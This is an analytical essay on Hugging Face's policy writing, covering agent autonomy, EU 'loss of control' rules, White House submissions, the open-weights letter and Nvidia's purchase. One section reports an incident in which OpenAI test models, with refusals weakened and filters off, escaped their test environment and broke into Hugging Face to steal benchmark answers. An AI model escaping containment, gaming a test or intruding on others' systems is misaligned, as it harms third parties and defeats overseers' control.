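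The paper's conclusions omit several of the post's points. The post recommends open source development as a counterweight to the few companies that might otherwise control agents, and describes the tools Hugging Face offers for building them. It also calls for research on how agents affect jobs and well-being, and for clear signs that tell people when they are dealing with an agent. The paper instead calls for wide use of the levels, reliable ways for people to override agents, and methods to check that agents stay within their limits. It keeps the recommendation that would restrict what people build with Hugging Face's software, but not the one for open source development, which best suits the company's business.

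Neither version reports an experiment, and Mitchell and colleagues' ratings are reasoned judgements based on earlier research, news articles, industry surveys and marketing. They say they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, yet they also rate assistance and efficiency as improving as autonomy rises. Their definition of full autonomy is also hard to apply. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent might or might not qualify depending on how tightly its developers confine it, and the scale does not specify how tight the limits must be.

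### "Loss of control" and the EU Code of Practice

The paper names "loss of control outside human-set guardrails" as a risk that increases with autonomy. A month later, another member of the team objected to "loss of control" as a category in EU rules.

The dispute concerned the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Hugging Face commented on each of its three drafts. According to Hugging Face's *Society & Ethics* page, Jernite found "a lot to like" in the first, especially on transparency. But in a post of 12 December 2024, Jernite argued that the draft neglected harms already arising from the widespread use of AI in infrastructure, commerce and public information, and gave too much weight to speculative dangers within models, which large developers preferred to study. Jernite wanted a shared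 research effort that included small developers and outside experts.

Kaffee's post of 13 March 2025 on the third draft of the Code was harsher. It described "loss of control" and "harmful manipulation" as scientifically unsubstantiated risks, and argued that including them would disproportionately burden open and small-scale developers. It also criticized the drafters for weakening requirements to disclose training data, energy use and test results, information that outsiders need to find evidence of risks.

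Supporters of the category could point to the AI Act, whose preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They could also reply that regulators cannot wait for a severe and possibly irreversible harm to occur before making a rule against it, and that requiring developers to look for a risk is one way to get the missing evidence. NTIA had similarly warned that proof of an open-weight model's danger might arrive only after its release. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept both loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess.

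Kaffee's claim about small developers is weaker than the demand for evidence. Most developers on the Hub fall below the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so its strictest duties do not apply to them. The Code could still affect them indirectly, for example if customers came to expect the same checks from everyone. The team also did not apply the demand for evidence consistently, since Mitchell and colleagues had relied on reasoning and historical analogy to recommend that nobody build a whole class of system.

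The two positions are compatible if "loss of control" means different things in each. Mitchell and colleagues were writing about people who deliberately let an agent act freely, whereas the Code imposes duties on the developer of the underlying model, whatever others later build with it. The two texts have different authors and appeared in different places, so a reader of both would have to work this out alone.

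Once the rules were settled, the team turned to helping developers follow them. In July and August 2025, it published a training data summary for SmolLM3, one of Hugging Face's own models, along with a flowchart of legal duties and a guide posted from Jernite's account.

### A small share of a busy blog

Plushcap's *Hugging Face Blog*, an outside index, lists 764 posts between January and 13 November 2026, including 99 in October. The index omits many earlier posts, so it cannot show how much the blog has grown. For May 2025 it lists two posts, while the team's catalogue lists four.

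The index is fuller from October 2025. It lists 90 posts for October and November, and the team's catalogue lists four, including two on energy and computing costs. This suggests that the team wrote about 4% of posts. The figure is rough because the index may omit some personal articles and people outside the team can also write about ethics.

Policy essays continued to appear in the first half of 2026. On 17 March the company published a review of the open source ecosystem under its organisation account (Hugging Face, 2026). *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on the main blog on 21 April, argued for openness after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. In May the blog's front page still listed "ethics" as a topic.

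By contrast, after the guidelines came out in June, none of the 20 titles on Hugging Face's *Community Blog & Articles* page that month concerns ethics or policy. One is about a multi-million-dollar deal for the company's storage service, an announcement that fits neither of the approved categories. Plushcap's latest 50 titles, from 29 October to 13 November, include no policy essays. Judging by the titles, three are about model safety and two about protecting personal data, mostly treated as engineering problems.

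This is weak evidence that the guidelines drove policy essays away. If the team still wrote about 4% of posts, a run of 50 with none by the team would happen by chance roughly one time in ten. The guidelines also cover only articles published through the site's editor, so staff can still publish an essay on the main blog.

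## The blog beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish policy arguments on their own websites, alongside product announcements and research. Both companies depend on closed models, which customers can use but not download. In March 2025, they and Hugging Face answered the same question from the White House, and in July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each described the same break-in. Readers can therefore compare how the companies write about the same subject.

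### Three answers to the White House

On 6 February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. It wanted a plan that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official collection of replies. That wording encouraged companies to present what they wanted as good for the country, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so.

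On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) responded to the White House's request for information on the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, responded on 13 March, and Hugging Face (2025) on 14 March with a submission signed by Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman. Each company also published a summary on its website. Hugging Face posted its summary on the main blog on 19 March as *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), while OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic published theirs under the company name.

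| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | Open models and open science make AI better, cheaper and more secure | People need the freedom to use AI | Very powerful AI may arrive by early 2027 |
| Main evidence | Test results, and the economics of open source software | User numbers, surveys and falling prices | Its own tests of AI models |
| Main dangers | Unreliable systems, high costs, dependence on a few suppliers | China, and a patchwork of state laws | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of models |
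| Main requests | Public computing power and data for open projects | Relief from state AI laws, and the right to train on copyrighted work | Government testing of models and tighter export controls |
| How readers can respond on the page | Comments and proposed edits | No means offered | No means offered |

Hugging Face mainly claims that open models already match closed ones while using fewer resources. It gives two examples. OlympicCoder, a model with 7 billion parameters that Hugging Face had trained, beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on difficult coding problems, and OLMo 2, from the research institute AI2, performed as well as OpenAI's o1-mini. Anyone can download both open models and repeat the tests. But two favourable results don't show that open models match closed ones in general, and the submission carelessly describes one of them inconsistently, with OlympicCoder beating Claude at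 mathematics in one place and at coding in another.

The economic evidence is less direct. The submission cites an estimate that the average country's GDP would be 2.2% lower without open source software, but this estimate supports the case for open AI models only by analogy.

Hugging Face therefore concludes that the government should pay for what small developers cannot afford. It asks for a full National AI Research Resource, the shared computing programme it had commented on in 2022, and wants a share of publicly funded computers to go to open source projects. It also asks for tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public data collections. Publishers were selling training data to large developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and Hugging Face feared that this would shut out small developers.

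On security, the company compares a model card to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that security staff can find weak ones. If developers publish a model's training data and methods, outsiders can examine it thoroughly enough to certify it for critical uses. Even if developers publish only the weights, an agency can run the model on computers with no network connection, which keeps sensitive information inside the agency.

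This argument is about the safety of a model's users and leaves out what other people might do with the model. Hugging Face had addressed the problem of recalling published weights in its 2024 response to NTIA but did not raise it with the White House.

In the submission, Hugging Face writes of "American values" and says the United States must lead in open source AI. The blog summary, written for an international audience of developers, leaves out the language of national leadership and keeps the technical case.

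OpenAI used that language in both places. Its post opens with "freedom of intelligence", meaning the freedom to benefit from AI without interference from autocratic governments or too much regulation at home. Lehane warns that China could force the Chinese company DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and complains of 781 AI bills in American states. Companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government would gain protection from state laws on the safety of advanced models. On copyright, Lehane argues that if Chinese developers can train on everything and American ones cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". Lehane gives only a few lines to the choice between open and closed models, calling it "a false choice" and saying the country needs both.

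Anthropic's texts are closer to a security briefing. The company forecasts systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. As evidence of danger, it reports that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It also tested DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, and found that it answered most questions about making such weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, though Anthropic says R1 was not yet capable enough to be a direct threat to national security. Anthropic asks the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build the capacity to test any powerful model, and extend export controls to more chips and to "certain model weights".

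Two of the three submissions cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for opposite purposes. Hugging Face uses it as a benchmark that a small open model could beat, and Anthropic uses it as a sign of how dangerous advanced models were becoming. Both could be right, since a narrow model can outperform it on coding problems without being able to help with a weapon.

Hugging Face's text is the most technical and least dramatic of the three. It was also the only one that readers could respond to on the same page, though proposed edits could change only the summary because the company had already filed the submission.

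### Two accounts of one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company reported this on its main blog on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. It wrote that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish, but that it could not tell whether the system used a closed model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards.

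On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had weakened their tendency to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could test their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models escaped the test environment and went to Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

The two companies describe the harm from different positions:

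- **Hugging Face** reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with public models, datasets or demos, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It apologised for any disruption.
- **OpenAI** said its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. A week later it added that they had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It called the incident "unprecedented" and thanked Hugging Face for its help, but the statement contains no apology.

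OpenAI's headline presents the two companies as partners addressing "a security incident during model evaluation" and does not identify whose models caused it. The statement begins with Hugging Face's disclosure and then turns to OpenAI's responsibility. The body is frank, though, with OpenAI admitting that it deliberately turned off the safeguards and saying that it needs better containment, monitoring and alignment.

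During the clean-up, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and first tried leading closed models. The requests contained real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked them. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own computers. This took hours instead of days and kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face's main lesson for other defenders is to have such a model ready, but it adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

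OpenAI also wants defenders to have capable models, but recommends that they apply to its trusted access programme, which gives approved organisations fuller use of OpenAI's models. It added Hugging Face to the programme after the attack. Each company therefore recommends the kind of product it offers. Trusted access would solve the problem of blocked requests if a victim had approval before an attack, but the victim would still have to send the evidence to an outside company.

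The independent programmer Willison (2026) sided with Hugging Face on this point and called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The incident also supports the case for closed models, because OpenAI could deactivate its prototype, encrypt it and restrict access to it, which no developer can do with published weights. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July that named the incident as an example of AI escaping human control.

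OpenAI added dated updates to the top of its statement, and Hugging Face later added a 23-page report to its own account. Fortune (2026) described strong pressure on OpenAI to match the report, and OpenAI eventually published a technical report with sections on network security, monitoring and alignment.

Only Hugging Face's post had a public discussion beneath it. One reader asked whether a small organisation without expensive hardware could analyse an attack in the same way, and another replied that four small machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Other comments were spam or jokes about the *Terminator* films. The discussion gave a few readers practical help, but it was not a serious review of the company's account.

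### The letter on open weights

A wider dispute broke out the same week. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

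On 24 July technology companies replied with an open letter, published on Microsoft's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Hugging Face, Nvidia and Meta signed it. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit "real and distinct risks", including the loss of control after release. They respond that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need it too, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They ask the government to expand access to computing power and shared datasets, to avoid "premature restrictions", and to deal with unlawful copying through specific laws without restricting distillation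 in general.

Much of this repeats what Hugging Face had argued since its newsletter on "ethical openness", but most of the industry now supports it. The letter acknowledges the loss of control more openly than the company's 2025 submission did. But it covers the risk only briefly before turning to the benefits for cyber defence, and it omits dangers for which defenders have no comparable remedy.

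Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he rejected the idea that giving everyone the same model generally helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. Anthropic wants safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and limits on chip exports and large-scale distillation.

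The technology writer Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic would in effect ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That is too strong, since many models would pass a safety test, but the test would affect developers of open and closed models differently. A company that finds a danger in a closed model can add filters and still sell access to it, while the developer of an open model has to make the weights themselves safe or keep them private. Anthropic's 2025 proposal to restrict exports of certain weights would also prevent their open release if it covered weights on a public website, because people in any country can download them.

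### Who gains from which argument

Hugging Face makes money from subscriptions and services built around models that other people share. Strict limits on open weights would reduce the supply of those models, so the company has a reason to play down the risks of releasing them.

The blog's choice of subjects gives the charge some support. Hugging Face's answer to the White House did not mention that releasing a model is irreversible, and its staff objected to "loss of control" as a category in the EU's Code of Practice.

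Other texts count against the charge, including the newsletter on "ethical openness" and the paper against fully autonomous agents. In July 2026 Hugging Face also told readers that the intruder had exploited flaws in the company's data processing, and that an open-weight model might have been responsible. Hugging Face did not yet know whether the model was open-weight, so a company writing only to protect its business could have left that possibility out.

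Hugging Face's defence is its long-standing argument that openness makes AI safer. Delangue repeated it in a quotation at the end of OpenAI's statement about the break-in, saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The defence is fair but limited, because the company still has a stake in openness. Its claims about what open models can do are fairly safe to rely on because others can test them. Its judgement of which risks matter is less reliable without support from someone who has no stake. NTIA's 2024 report provided that support for only part of the company's case.

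The closed laboratories have interests as well. The Next Web quotes a critic who says Anthropic held back because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Anthropic would lose customers to a free model nearly as good as Claude, and a testing rule could delay such a model. However, Amodei had argued for years that developers lose control of published weights, so Anthropic did not invent the objection in response to Kimi K3. Others can also check Anthropic's claim about R1, because the model's weights are public. Anthropic's case for strict testing rests mainly on its forecasts about biology, which are harder to check.

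OpenAI's position is less clear. It called DeepSeek a security risk in 2025, but in 2026 it signed a letter against restrictions on a category of models that, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Chinese developers dominate. It signed only after its absence had attracted attention. Signing did not require OpenAI to release anything, so it gave up little, and Fortune (2026) questioned whether the large companies' support was genuine.

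Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang co-wrote the letter, has the simplest interest. It sells the chips people use to train and run models, and free models give more people a reason to buy those chips.

### Nvidia's purchase

A month after the letter, Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*, covered the first reports of a deal. Hugging Face had annual revenue of about $150 million and had been valued at $4.5 billion in 2023. On 3 September, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, confirmed the agreement for $12,930,300,000, with about $11.9 billion going to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees.

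Nvidia and Hugging Face have signed the agreement but not completed the sale. EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) that they still expected to finish in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, as Stan (2026) explains in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

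Hugging Face's independence was a sensitive subject before the sale. Nusca (2026) recalls in *It's official* that the company had turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly to avoid one dominant investor. According to Channel Insider's *Nvidia Buys Hugging Face in $12.9 Billion AI Deal*, Delangue called much of the earlier reporting "quite far from the reality" and said the company had refused many offers before deciding that Nvidia was the right owner. Huang writes that Delangue approached Nvidia. Nvidia's rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round, so no single chipmaker had controlled it before the sale.

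Huang promises that the Hub will remain open to models from every developer, that users will be free to choose other companies' chips and cloud services, and that the Hugging Face brand will survive. The Italian technology firm noze points out that outsiders can check several of these promises in the Hub's software. Huang makes no promise about the blog or Hugging Face's research and policy work. Delangue announced the deal on the social network X, and the blog had carried no post about it when noze wrote on 3 September.

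*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that Delangue said the founders and the whole staff would join Nvidia and run an "independently neutral platform". Any ethics and policy authors still at Hugging Face when the sale closes will therefore work for a chipmaker. This may change little on open weights, because the two companies already agree. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia has described limits on open source AI and Chinese models as a risk to its business.

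Energy is a more likely source of conflict. Luccioni's posts cover AI's energy use, and Hugging Face's submission to the White House asked for federal efficiency standards and for research into smaller models that need less computing power. Nvidia sells the hardware whose electricity use such posts measure, and has given no public assurance that their authors will remain free to criticise it.
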